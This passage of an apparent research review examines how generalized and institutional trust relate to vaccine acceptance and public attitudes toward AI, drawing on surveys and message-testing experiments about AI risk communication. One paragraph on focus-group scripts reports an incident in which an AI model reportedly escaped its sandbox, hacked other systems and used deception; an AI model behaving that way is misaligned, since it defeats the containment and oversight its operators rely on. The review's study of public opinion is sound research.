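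One reason may be that people could rely on someone else. Over 84% of the Lithuanians trusted science. A person who thinks a drug company would hide a side effect may still expect independent scientists to find it. People who were more worried about catching COVID-19 were also keener on the vaccine, and fear of a disease can lead someone to accept a vaccine from people they dislike.

Jennings and colleagues' seven-country survey also distinguished distrust of the government, such as thinking that it treats "people like me" unfairly, from mistrust, which is being cautious or unsure about it. With other attitudes held fixed, people who distrusted the government more were less willing to get vaccinated, but mistrust made no significant difference. People who are merely wary of the government can apparently weigh its advice and often follow it, like the people with "critical trust" in British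 research on risk regulation.

Trust without vaccination is also common. At least 15% of the Lithuanians trusted science but did not intend to get vaccinated as soon as they could, perhaps because they were young or wanted to wait. In Brazil, people who trusted the political authorities more were *less* willing to get vaccinated. Jennings and colleagues attribute this to President Jair Bolsonaro, a sceptic about COVID-19 vaccines, whose supporters were more likely to share his views.

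The Brazilian result shows that trust in those in power carries over to a technology only if they recommend it. The carry-over view usually assumes that they do, because reactor operators, for example, always recommend reactors.

### Whether the vaccine works and who recommends it

*Mistrust and Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories* describes three levels of trust in vaccination: trust in the vaccine itself, in those who give it, such as nurses, and in policymakers. A person can trust at one level and not at another, for example by thinking that a vaccine works well but that the health minister is a liar.

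Willingness to get vaccinated measures acceptance, so it doesn't show who believes in the benefits. A man who doubts that a vaccine does much may get it anyway to visit his mother in a care home, while a 25-year-old who is sure it works may not bother.

*From Vaccine Skepticism to Institutional Distrust*, a recent review, argues that trust in institutions plays a central role in vaccine acceptance, alongside worries about the vaccines themselves. It also describes research in which people who saw scientific institutions as credible were much more likely to think vaccines safe, effective and good for society. Distrust of institutions may therefore reduce acceptance largely by making people worry about the vaccines, rather than acting as a separate cause.

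Evidence on trust in scientists fits the carry-over view better than the targeted-distrust view. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* found that, with all answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, people who trusted scientists most scored 0.50 higher on belief in vaccines than those who trusted them least, and 0.44 lower on worry about vaccines. Trust was linked to hopes about as strongly as to fears. In the British survey about AI, by contrast, distrust of corporations was almost twice as closely linked to worries as to hopes.

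One reason for the difference may be that a vaccine's benefits are harder to see than those of a translation app, since people don't notice when a vaccine has kept them from catching measles. They have to rely on scientists to know both that the benefit is real and that the risk is small. People may also trust scientists on different grounds than they trust corporations.

The same study found that people who thought scientists agreed about vaccines supported vaccination more, especially if they trusted scientists. Sturgis and colleagues measured agreement among the public instead. The study found no causal evidence that perceiving a consensus among scientists makes people support vaccination.

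### What people say and what they do

Stated intentions can overestimate actual vaccination rates. In the Lithuanian survey, 83% of people over 60 intended to get vaccinated, more than in any younger group, but Lithuania later had relatively low vaccination rates among its elderly. The survey used an online panel, and older people who answer online surveys are probably not typical of their age group.

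Stated intentions can also underestimate how many people will get vaccinated. In early 2021, 65% of German adults had been vaccinated or wanted the vaccine as soon as they could get it. By January 2022, 72% of the whole population, including children, was fully vaccinated. Many people who hesitated must have later decided to get vaccinated, which is not surprising given that 12% had said they would do so after waiting a little longer.

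Whether people got vaccinated is also an imperfect measure of their attitudes. Lithuania introduced restrictions on unvaccinated people in the second half of 2021, so some people may have got vaccinated to keep going to restaurants. In poorer countries, many people who wanted a vaccine could not get one, which is why *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* left those countries out of its analysis of vaccination coverage.

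Even so, attitudes and actions tend to go together across countries. *Spatiotemporal trends in COVID-19 vaccine sentiments on a social media platform* found that, between November 2020 and March 2022, countries where users expressed more acceptance of the vaccines also had higher coverage, after controlling for other national characteristics. Studies that link a person's trust to that same person's vaccination are harder to find. *How populist-aligned views affect receipt of non-COVID-19-related public health interventions*, a systematic review, includes a survey of 968 Americans about the H1N1 vaccine. Those who trusted the federal government to handle the outbreak had about 1.6 times the odds of uptake, and the odds ratio for trust in the local healthcare system was almost the same. But the survey took place in October 2009, when the vaccine was only beginning to reach clinics, so many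 respondents may have been reporting plans to get vaccinated.

### How far vaccines are like other technologies

Vaccination has a safety record going back generations, so doctors can point to that as well as their own trustworthiness. A new technology has no such record. The COVID-19 vaccines were in between, because vaccination was familiar but some of these vaccines used a new method.

People can also refuse a vaccine if they distrust its maker. They can protest or vote against a nearby nuclear reactor, but they can't individually opt out of it, or of the program their bank uses to assess loans. The link between trust and vaccination is therefore a poor guide to how strongly distrust will affect support for technologies that people can't avoid.

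The free-rider argument for generalized trust mostly does not apply beyond vaccines. A cancer drug, for example, works equally well for a patient whether or not strangers take it. Trust in strangers was unusually likely to matter for vaccines, yet the results among individuals were still mixed. Any link between trust in strangers and hopes for AI, such as the small one in the British survey, probably needs a different explanation.

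The effect of social consensus could extend beyond vaccines, because people look to others for guidance on anything they can't judge themselves. However, many parents were vaccinated as children and think of vaccination as normal, and that kind of consensus takes decades to form.

The result from Brazil probably generalizes best to other technologies, because it does not depend on anything specific to vaccines. People who trust a politician, scientist or company will tend to be more hopeful about a technology if that person or company praises it, and more afraid of it if they warn against it. Researchers who want to predict optimism from trust therefore need to know what the people respondents trust are saying about the technology.

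## How large an impact people expect from AI

Researchers who want to predict optimism about AI from trust also need to know how large an impact people expect AI to have. Someone who expects it to transform medicine, work and war has much more reason to care who controls it than someone who expects only small improvements to existing software. The size of the expected impact may therefore affect how much trust matters, but few surveys measure it separately from whether people expect the impact to be good.

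### Direction and size on one scale

In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Americans rated the expected impact of AI from 1 ("definitely negative") to 7 ("definitely positive"). An answer of 7 shows that a person is sure the impact will be good, but not how large they expect it to be. Someone certain that AI will only make their emails a little clearer could reasonably choose 7.

A scale from "very harmful" to "very beneficial" measures the size of the expected impact to some extent, but it combines size and direction in a single number. Researchers can separate the two by setting the midpoint to 0, so that the sign of an answer gives the direction and its distance from 0 gives the size. Answers of −3 and 3 are then opposite expectations of equally large effects.

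A single question about whether AI will do more good or harm works for people who expect mostly one or the other, but it fails for people who expect a lot of both. For example, three invented people each rate the good and the harm they expect from 0 to 3, then answer the single question by subtracting the harm from the good. A person who expects a lot of both would give about the same answer as a person who expects little of either.

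| Person | Good expected | Harm expected | Answer on the single scale | Good plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karin, who thinks AI is a fad | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lucy, who expects a few handy gadgets | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tom, who expects new cures and mass unemployment | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

Tom looks just like Karin on the single scale, although he expects far more change than either of the others. The sum of separate ratings for good and harm shows this difference. But it misses changes that people consider neither good nor bad, such as new writing habits, which is another reason to ask separately how much change people expect.

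An average rating can hide the fact that many people are both enthusiastic and worried about AI. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 77% of respondents agreed that they felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of AI chatbots, and 70% agreed that they felt worried about the risks, so at least 47% agreed with both. On a slider from 0 (AI will create more harms than benefits) to 100 (more benefits than harms), the same people averaged 56.7. Someone who saw only that average might think that the British are mildly pleased with AI and not very interested in it.

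Distance from the midpoint can also mislead researchers who compare trusting and distrusting people. If trust and the answers are jointly normal, then

covariance of trust with distance = covariance of trust with the answer × (share above the midpoint − share below it)

If trusting people give slightly more favourable answers, they will seem to expect a larger impact in a hopeful country, where most people are above the midpoint and more favourable answers are usually further from it. In a gloomy country they will seem to expect a smaller one. With 69% of people above the midpoint, a correlation of 0.16 between trust and the answers would produce a correlation of about 0.09 between trust and distance from the midpoint. Researchers could easily mistake this correlation for a real difference in how much change people expect.

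### Opinion of AI in 2026

Most current polls measure whether people feel positive or negative about AI rather than how large an impact they expect. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of 37 countries in which optimism outweighed concern, although people in Western countries were very worried. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI in every country surveyed except the United States, Egypt and Palestine.

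Gallup asked about trust separately from expected impact. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that some people who felt positive about AI said they did not trust its results. Gallup's question was about trust in a device, and asked only whether people trust AI to provide accurate information. Diego-Rosell told Gault that trust in AI can also involve whether people think it is safe, fair and likely to serve their interests.

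Americans are much gloomier about AI than most of the world. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys with random samples and finds more negative than positive views in all of them. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. When Pew first asked in 2021, the ratio of concerned to excited was about two to one.

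But the share of positive answers depends heavily on wording, as two of these pollsters' questions show. The second row comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a September survey.

| Pollster | Choice | Positive | Negative | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, in Roser | More excited, more concerned, or equally both | 9% | 52% | 37% chose the middle answer |
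| Quinnipiac University Poll | More good or more harm in day-to-day life | 34% | 53% | 13% gave no opinion |

The negative shares are almost the same, but Quinnipiac's positive share is nearly four times Pew's. Many people who choose Pew's middle answer may lean positive when they have to choose a side. The questions also differ in other ways, and people may feel more cheerful about AI's effect on their own day than about AI in general. Google, which has an interest in the result, says that 33% of Americans are more excited about AI's possibilities than concerned about its risks, close to Quinnipiac's positive share.

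Middle answers are popular elsewhere too. In Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, a median of 42% of people across 25 countries were equally concerned and excited, 34% were more concerned and 16% were more excited. In YouGov's *AI's rise sparks more caution than optimism across 17 markets*, 22% chose "cautious" as the word for their feelings, 17% "concerned", 16% "optimistic" and 7% "excited". People who feel cautious may still expect AI to do a lot of good.

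One survey in Roser's comparison gives some indication of how large an effect people expect from AI, as well as whether they expect it to be good or bad. In October 2026, Ipsos found that 17% of Americans thought AI was an "extremely bad" thing for society and 2% an "extremely good" one. Nearly nine in ten of those with an extreme view were negative, compared with about six in ten of those who took a side in the Quinnipiac poll. Americans who expect enormous effects seem more likely to be afraid than those who expect moderate ones, but this is only weak evidence because the two surveys asked different questions.

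Many people also expect large benefits from AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a September Economist/YouGov poll in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The title suggests that people can expect big benefits and still see big risks.

Opinion also depends on which effects people have in mind. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans are optimistic about scientific advances from AI but worried about jobs. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reports similar pessimism about jobs from a Pew survey of 37 countries, which is separate from Gallup's. According to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), 44% of American adults expect AI to have a positive impact on medical care over the next 20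 years, but only 24% expect one on schools. People who answer a question about AI in general have to average over these fields, and pollsters don't know how much weight each person gives to each field.

### More concern for society than for oneself

People tend to worry more about what AI will do to society than about what it will do to them. In *Study Report*, Travis M. describes a study of 403 Americans by the organisation Clearer Thinking in October 2025. In the study, 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, and 35% were highly concerned about its effects on their own lives. Just over half (54%) were equally concerned about both, while 43% were more concerned about society and 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives.

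Chalfant reports that, among adults who had heard of AI, Gallup found majorities in 25 countries who said it would improve their daily lives, but majorities in only 18 who said it would have a positive impact on their country.

One possible reason people expect AI to harm society more than it harms them is that they judge its effects on themselves from experience and its effects on society from the news. A woman who uses a chatbot to plan meals knows that it helps her. She may also have read about thousands of people losing their jobs or savings to AI without knowing any of them. The harm to society may also be larger, because it includes harm to everyone else.

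Another possible reason is that much of what people fear about AI is how others will use it. Clearer Thinking also asked about 16 concerns, and people worried most about misinformation, scams or manipulation, and authoritarian control. All three involve people using AI against other people, so someone who distrusts strangers might be especially likely to expect them. Travis M. doesn't report a measure of trust, so the study can't show whether distrustful people worry more about society than about themselves.

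The study suggests that people have a general level of concern, since those who worried more about one of the 16 problems tended to worry more about the others, with an average correlation of 0.48. Age, gender, education, politics, income and other background characteristics together accounted for only 8% of the variation in people's average concern, and how much they said they knew about AI made no significant difference. Trust could explain some of the remaining variation, as could many other things. The sample was small and came from Clearer Thinking's own recruitment platform.

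### Whether trusting people expect more change

Very little research has examined whether generalized trust affects how large an impact people expect from AI or other technologies. Studies that measure trust usually measure whether people favour a technology, and studies of expected change rarely measure trust.

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to measuring how large an impact people expect from AI. It surveyed 1,100 people, a sample meant to represent the German population, about 71 statements on what AI will do in the next ten years, such as "improves our health" and "determines warfare". Each person saw 15 randomly chosen statements and rated how likely each was to come true (expectancy), how risky it was for them, how useful it was, and how positive or negative it was overall (value). The researchers converted the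 ratings to a scale from −100 to 100.

On average, people rated the AI developments as fairly likely (12.7), quite risky (34.7), neither useful nor useless (−5.2) and rather bad (−19.7). In *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* (Dolan, 2025), Brauner says this negative view could be due to German culture or the choice of statements.

Someone who expects most of the 15 developments to happen probably expects AI to have a large impact, but expectancy doesn't measure impact directly. A person can be sure that AI will tell jokes and think it hardly matters. People who expected more of the developments tended to see both more risk (correlation 0.212) and more benefit (0.143) in AI, but expectancy was not significantly correlated with overall value.

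The published correlations make it possible to calculate how expectancy relates to size and direction. Benefit and risk correlated at −0.639 with each other. If both have the same standard deviation, then

correlation of expectancy with benefit plus risk = (0.143 + 0.212) / √(2 + 2 × (−0.639)) ≈ 0.42

correlation of expectancy with benefit minus risk = (0.143 − 0.212) / √(2 − 2 × (−0.639)) ≈ −0.04

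The amount of change people expected was therefore moderately related to the total of good and harm they saw in AI, and almost unrelated to the balance between them. This is good evidence that people judge how large AI's impact will be separately from whether it will be good or bad. A habit of ticking the same end of every scale can't easily explain this result, because the risk scale ended with "high-risk" and the benefit scale with "useless".

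Brauner and colleagues also review an earlier survey of over 10,000 people in eight countries. Respondents across these countries broadly agreed that AI would have a significant effect on society, but Americans, Canadians and Australians were mostly worried about it, while Indians, Brazilians and Nigerians were more excited.

Brauner and colleagues measured interpersonal trust with a three-item scale. They reasoned that people tend to treat technology as a social being, so trust in other people might carry over to AI. But they report no significant correlation between interpersonal trust and expectancy, risk, benefit or value, and they left it out of their regressions. They do report correlations for other traits. For example, people who were more open to new experiences expected more of the developments to happen (0.136), and people who felt better prepared to use AI saw more benefit in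 it (0.274).

Trust may still make a small difference. Brauner and colleagues give no figures for trust, and the smallest of these correlations they count as significant is 0.094, so a correlation of 0.05 between trust and either expectancy or benefit would probably not have reached significance. The result does suggest that any link between trusting people in general and expecting AI to change a lot is weak, at least in Germany.

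*P(doom) versus AI optimism* reports that Americans who are more agreeable and less lonely tend to have more favourable views of AI's large-scale impact. Agreeable people are often trusting, so generalized trust might be part of the reason. But these views concern whether the impact will be good or bad, not how large it will be.

The best data on generalized trust and opinions of AI come from *Support for AI Development* (Jones 2024), whose latest version covers April 2024 to May 2026. Jones, a sociologist who paid for the survey himself, used a computer program to recruit 11 Americans from an online panel every day, 8,551 in all. They answered the usual question about whether most people can be trusted, and said how much they agreed with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". Jones scored their agreement from −3 to 3.

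Trusting people averaged 1.11 and careful people 0.89. The 0.22 gap is statistically reliable but small. It is about a third of the gap between men (1.34) and women (0.67), and about the same as the difference associated with one extra point on a 0-to-10 scale of willingness to take risks. Jones compared the trusting and careful groups without adjusting for age, sex or anything else, so other differences between the groups may account for some of the gap.

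Jones guessed that less trusting people would foresee "nefarious applications of AI" and support it less. They did support it less, but he calls it remarkable that even distrustful people supported AI on average. His survey measured acceptance, so it can't show whether these people expected great benefits, small risks or only a modest impact.

### When the same distrust changes the verdict

An invented example shows how distrustful people could be optimists now and pessimists later without becoming any more distrustful. Suppose that people judge AI by the following rule:

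net value = benefit − chance of misuse × harm

A trusting person puts the chance that somebody will misuse AI at 0.2, and a distrustful person puts it at 0.4. They agree about how much good AI will do and how much harm misuse would cause.

| Benefit and harm | Trusting person | Distrustful person |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit 6, harm 10 | 6 − 0.2 × 10 = 4 | 6 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Benefit 6, harm 20 | 6 − 0.2 × 20 = 2 | 6 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
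| Benefit 12, harm 20 | 12 − 0.2 × 20 = 8 | 12 − 0.4 × 20 = 4 |

When the possible harm is 10, both people are optimists, and a survey that only counted optimists would find no difference between them. When the harm is 20 and the benefit is still 6, only the distrustful person becomes a pessimist. A person becomes a pessimist when the chance of misuse exceeds the benefit divided by the harm. With a benefit of 6, this happens once the harm passes 15 for the distrustful person and 30 for the trusting person.

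A larger impact alone does not change either person's verdict. In the third row, AI becomes twice as useful and twice as dangerous, and both people remain optimists. Distrust affects the verdict when the harm people imagine grows faster than the benefit. In either case, the gap between the two people doubles from 2 to 4, because it equals the harm multiplied by the difference between the chances of misuse they expect.

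The numbers are only an illustration, but people do seem to weigh benefits against risks in roughly this way. Across the 71 statements in the German survey, average benefit and average risk together accounted for 96.5% of the variation in average value, with standardized coefficients of 0.67 for benefit and −0.49 for risk. Averaging over many people makes this relation look much more regular than it is in any one person's judgments.

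The assumption that distrust affects only the chance of misuse is more doubtful. It is a simple form of the targeted-distrust view, and it fits Schepman and Rodway's finding that distrust of corporations is associated mainly with negative attitudes to AI. If distrust also lowers the benefit people expect, as the carry-over view predicts, a distrustful person could be pessimistic even when the possible harm is small.

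People may also disagree less about the chance of misuse than the example assumes. Germans rated "is misused by criminals" the riskiest of the 71 statements and the second most likely to come true, just behind self-driving cars. If nearly everybody expects criminals to misuse AI, trusting and distrustful people may disagree mainly about how often it will happen and whether anyone will stop it.

People also worry about dangers other than misuse. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. The danger from autonomous agents has no obvious connection to distrust of strangers, but it is connected to distrust of the companies that are supposed to control the agents. 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Since 34% expected AI to do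 more good than harm in their daily lives, at least 8% must have expected this while having little or no trust in those leaders.

### Data that could test the example

If the example is roughly right, the gap between trusting and distrustful people should widen as people come to see AI as more dangerous. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals worried about this happening rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed (45% and 44%).

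In Jones's survey, which covers part of this period, support for AI development rose until about April 2025 and then fell by nearly one point a year on a seven-point scale. He predicts that the link between trust and support will strengthen as people increasingly see AI as risky and as "dangerous in untrusted hands". He found only weak evidence that the link between support and willingness to take risks had strengthened over time, and he does not report testing whether the link between support and trust had.

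Anyone could run that test, because Jones publishes the answers, but it would detect only a large change. His confidence interval for the gap implies a standard error of about 0.036 for the whole sample. Splitting the sample into an earlier and a later half would give a standard error of about 0.07 for the change in the gap. The gap would have to grow by about 0.2, for example from 0.12 to 0.32, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

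American politics also offers a rough test of the role of institutional trust. In 2025, 54% of Republicans and Republican-leaning people trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic-leaning people, according to Pew Research Center. In the example, news about more dangerous AI would change the views of people who distrust those in charge more than the views of people who trust them. That fits the sharp rise in fear among liberals but not conservatives. It also fits Jones's finding that Republicans have supported AI development more than Democrats since December 2024, the month after their party won the presidency and both houses of Congress. But party leaders' opinions of AI could produce the same pattern, as Bolsonaro's opinion of vaccines seems to have done in Brazil.

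The German survey could provide a more direct test, because Brauner and colleagues also publish their data. They averaged each person's ratings over all the statements, which would hide a link with trust that existed only where the stakes were high. If the example is right, trusting and distrustful people should give similar ratings to AI as a conversation partner in elderly care, which respondents thought fairly safe, but different ratings to AI that determines warfare. Only about 230 people rated each statement, too few to detect a small difference, but the ten riskiest statements together would provide over 2,300 ratings, as would the ten safest.

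## What this means for communicating AI risk

People who distrust corporations worry more about AI, but criticising corporations may not make people worry more. To test whether a message works, researchers have to show it to people chosen at random and compare their answers with those of people who saw a different message or none. Researchers have run several such experiments on AI since 2024, which make it possible to check the advice that follows from each of the four explanations.

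### What follows from each explanation

On the carry-over view, people judge AI by the people behind it, and they will probably judge a warning about AI by the person who gives it. Communicators should therefore choose speakers their listeners trust, and expect criticism of AI companies to lower hopes for AI as well as raise fears.

The targeted-distrust view suggests not trying to dampen people's hopes about AI. A listener who thinks that AI will cure diseases and that its makers are greedy already has a reason to want outside checks on the makers. Communicators can discuss who controls the technology and how to restrain them.

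If the substitution view is right, listeners who distrust people need to hear that people choose what data a machine is trained on, what goals it is given and who owns it.

On the attitude-first view, arguments about particular benefits and risks matter less than whether people like AI. A vivid story may change more minds than statistics, and a warning about one kind of harm should make people more pessimistic about AI in general. Who gives the warning should matter little, because people who like AI will tend to distrust anyone who warns against it.

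### Warnings about extinction and about nearer harms

Some critics fear that warnings about human extinction distract the public from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group saw five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups saw headlines about AI's present harms or benefits, and a control group saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how large their impact would be.

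The extinction headlines raised concern about catastrophe, increasing ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. Only the second experiment showed any sign of a reduction, with people who had read about extinction rating the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The published p-value of 0.45 implies a standard error of about 0.15, so a true fall of more than 0.2 points is unlikely.

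This is good evidence that people can worry about both kinds of harm. But people can rate every harm as very worrying, whereas governments have limited money and newspapers have limited space. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore notes that the result does not show whether talk of extinction distracts institutions.

Raising concern is also easier than getting people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper by people from campaign groups, tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The paper suggests this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to things they can relate to their own lives. Public opinion may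 have changed since then, as fear of AI ending humanity has risen sharply among American liberals.

A Chinese experiment also suggests that people react most to harms that could affect them personally. In *Benefit–Risk Perceptions and Public GenAI Acceptance*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed how 984 internet users rated their attitude to using AI tools such as DeepSeek, on a scale from 1 to 9. Three groups had each just read a paragraph warning of a different risk (harm to society, losses to individuals or ethical problems), and a control group had read nothing. All three paragraphs lowered acceptance, and the one about individual losses lowered it most.

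That paragraph may simply have been the most frightening, since it mentioned a 35% fall in the income of low-skilled workers. All three paragraphs also mentioned threats to jobs, so they did not cleanly separate the kinds of harm. The experiment doesn't show whether the warnings made people expect less benefit from AI, because Ma and colleagues asked people how useful AI tools were before showing them the warnings. They also did not test any messages about benefits.

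Longer warnings may raise concern more than a single paragraph does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk and discussion. The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who already knew more about the subject changed their estimates less. The audience had chosen to attend, and there was no control group. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts who were given articles about AI safety to read became only slightly more concerned, and the change was too small to be conclusive.

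### Reactions to news about AI

Most people learn about AI from ordinary news rather than warnings. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (2025), Nikolova and Angrisani gave 1,491 American adults three short news items each in March and April 2024. About half read about AI, and the rest read about other science in the same three fields. After each item, they rated the statement "I trust this innovation/advance based on the information provided" from 1 to 5.

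| Field | AI news | Other science news | How much lower trust was for AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | What the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can do | How babies learn language through rhythm | 0.75 |
| Medicine | An algorithm that detects cervical cancer | A possible treatment for ovarian cancer | 0.23 |
| Dating | Romantic relationships with chatbots | Brain chemistry and romantic love | 1.22 |

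People trusted the AI advances less than the non-AI advances in all three fields. This doesn't show that reading about AI lowered anyone's trust in it, because there was no comparison group that read nothing. The AI and non-AI items also differed in other ways. Someone can accept a finding about the brain chemistry of love but disapprove of falling in love with a chatbot, and that disapproval would count as mistrust of AI.

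The reasons for the gap seem to vary by field. In medicine, lower excitement about the AI advance accounted for about half of the gap, and greater fear for less than a tenth. In language, fear was the largest of the four factors the researchers examined. In dating, people saw less benefit to humanity in the chatbots. However, participants rated their excitement, fear and trust at the same time, so trusting an advance may have made them excited about it, which would fit the attitude-first view.

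The experiment is also a small test of whether trust in people carries over to AI. If it does, we would expect agreeable people, who tend to be trusting, to trust both the cancer treatment and the cancer-detecting algorithm more than other people do. They trusted the treatment more, by 0.21 standard deviations, but not the algorithm (0.21 − 0.25 = −0.04). This was one of 15 such comparisons, so it could be a chance result.

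Men trusted the two medical advances almost equally, while women trusted the AI one about 0.35 standard deviations less than the other. If a communicator talks about "AI" without naming a use, the audience is left to choose one, and the large gap between medicine and dating suggests that this choice matters a lot.

### Who gives the warning

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) is the strongest test of whether the messenger matters. In the study, 2,142 Americans were randomly assigned to read that AI saves energy, to read that it consumes enormous amounts of energy, or to read nothing. Some of the texts came from a scientist and others from a journalist. Participants rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. Reading that AI saves energy raised the average rating by 20.5 points, and reading that it consumes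 energy lowered it by 29.4. Changing the messenger altered these effects by about 2 points or less. The messenger made a significant difference to just one of the many outcomes, interest in an AI-enabled fridge.

The carry-over view implies that communicators should concentrate on who is speaking, and this result is evidence against that. The experiment with leaflets about genetically modified food had a similar result. But scientists and journalists are not very different messengers here, because the journalist was reporting scientists' findings. A company or a government minister might have made more of a difference.

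Brodeur and colleagues also found some support for the attitude-first view. The bad news about energy lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity in general by 10.5 points, although it did not mention most of the ways AI could affect humanity. The good news had no significant effect on these expectations, possibly because it was about energy use in buildings, while the bad news was about AI more broadly.

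Company insiders who warn about their own product should be credible because they seem to be speaking against their interests, but they may also be advertising how powerful the product is. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) quotes a former technology executive who thinks the warnings are partly fundraising and partly ego. It also reports a consultancy chief executive's view that some reflect genuine concern.

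Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of US focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. Participants turned a dial to show how they felt about what they were hearing. In the first round, the script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies. Liberal participants found this fairly convincing, but conservative participants did not.

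For the second round, Engagious replaced the three men with an account of an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A model made by OpenAI had escaped its "sandbox" (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked others and used deception. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says most participants had not heard of the incident and many were horrified. A real event seems more persuasive than a prediction by someone with a stake in the matter. But this was not a randomised experiment, and Engagious also changed other parts of the script, for example admitting that the dangers sound like science fiction.

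Scientists may have less authority on AI than on other subjects. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) found that Americans had a lower opinion of AI scientists than of scientists in general or climate scientists, mainly because they doubted AI scientists' prudence. People may not distinguish between a university researcher who studies the dangers of AI and an engineer who builds it.

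Government officials have received the least attention. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Meijuan Zhang, 2026) contains the data from an experiment in which 635 Chinese adults saw a mock social media post about a risk from AI. The post came from one of six sources, including scientists, governments and AI companies. This is the right comparison, but each source had only about 106 readers. With groups that small, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two sources only if the true difference were at least about 0.4 standard deviations. The American results on scientists and journalists suggest that differences between messengers could be much smaller.

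### Hopes for AI and support for safeguards

People's hopes for AI seem to have little to do with their views on regulating it, so arguing that AI's benefits are exaggerated may do little to build support for safeguards. For *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) surveyed 3,524 American adults in May 2021. They asked whether AI would benefit respondents and society, and whether respondents supported using it, managing it carefully and having the government regulate it. People who expected more benefit were much more supportive of using AI, but expected benefit had far less influence on their views about management and regulation.

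People with high incomes, city residents and people with analytical jobs expected more personal benefit from AI than others did, and were also more likely to want careful management and regulation. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also surveyed 425 students at the end of a graduate course on AI. On five-point scales, the students rated AI's benefit to society 0.82 points higher than the public did. Yet they supported government regulation as much as the public did, and careful management slightly more (by 0.28 points). If optimism led people to oppose rules, we would expect the students to want fewer than the public did.

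The survey has two weaknesses. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues assumed that expected benefit affects support for governance rather than the reverse, and they acknowledge that other models could fit the answers equally well. They also did not ask whether people would accept rules that delayed the benefits, and it is easy to support "careful management" if it means giving nothing up.

The experiment by Brodeur and colleagues is a useful check because it changed people's expectations directly. Bad news about energy use raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points on a 200-point scale. Good news lowered it by 4.2 points, though this change was not quite statistically significant. Support for regulation moved by about 2 points for every 10 points that either message moved people's view of AI's effect on the environment. Good news about AI may therefore reduce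 support for regulation a little. But the control group's average was 42, well above the midpoint of 0, so people who read the good news still favoured regulation on average.

Participants supported the six safeguards that Engagious tested, including incident reporting and a "kill switch", whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, found that most Americans thought companies should either never develop expert-level AI or do so only after confirming that it was safe and controllable, although many saw its benefits as good reasons to develop it.

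Communicators therefore do not need to make people less optimistic to win support for safeguards. They may need to do so to win support for a long halt to AI development, because a halt would prevent or delay the benefits optimists hope for.

### Trust in government and support for regulation

Fear of AI has a much closer link with support for restrictions than hope does. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. Respondents said how far they supported slowing down AI development, and banning some advanced AI, such as systems smarter than humans. These are the standardized coefficients when all four attitudes and personal characteristics such as age and politics are in the model:

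| Attitude | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Trust in government | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.18 | −0.16 |

Bullock and colleagues did not measure perceived benefit, so the survey can't show whether people who expect more benefits support restrictions less. It also can't show that raising people's fears would make them want restrictions.

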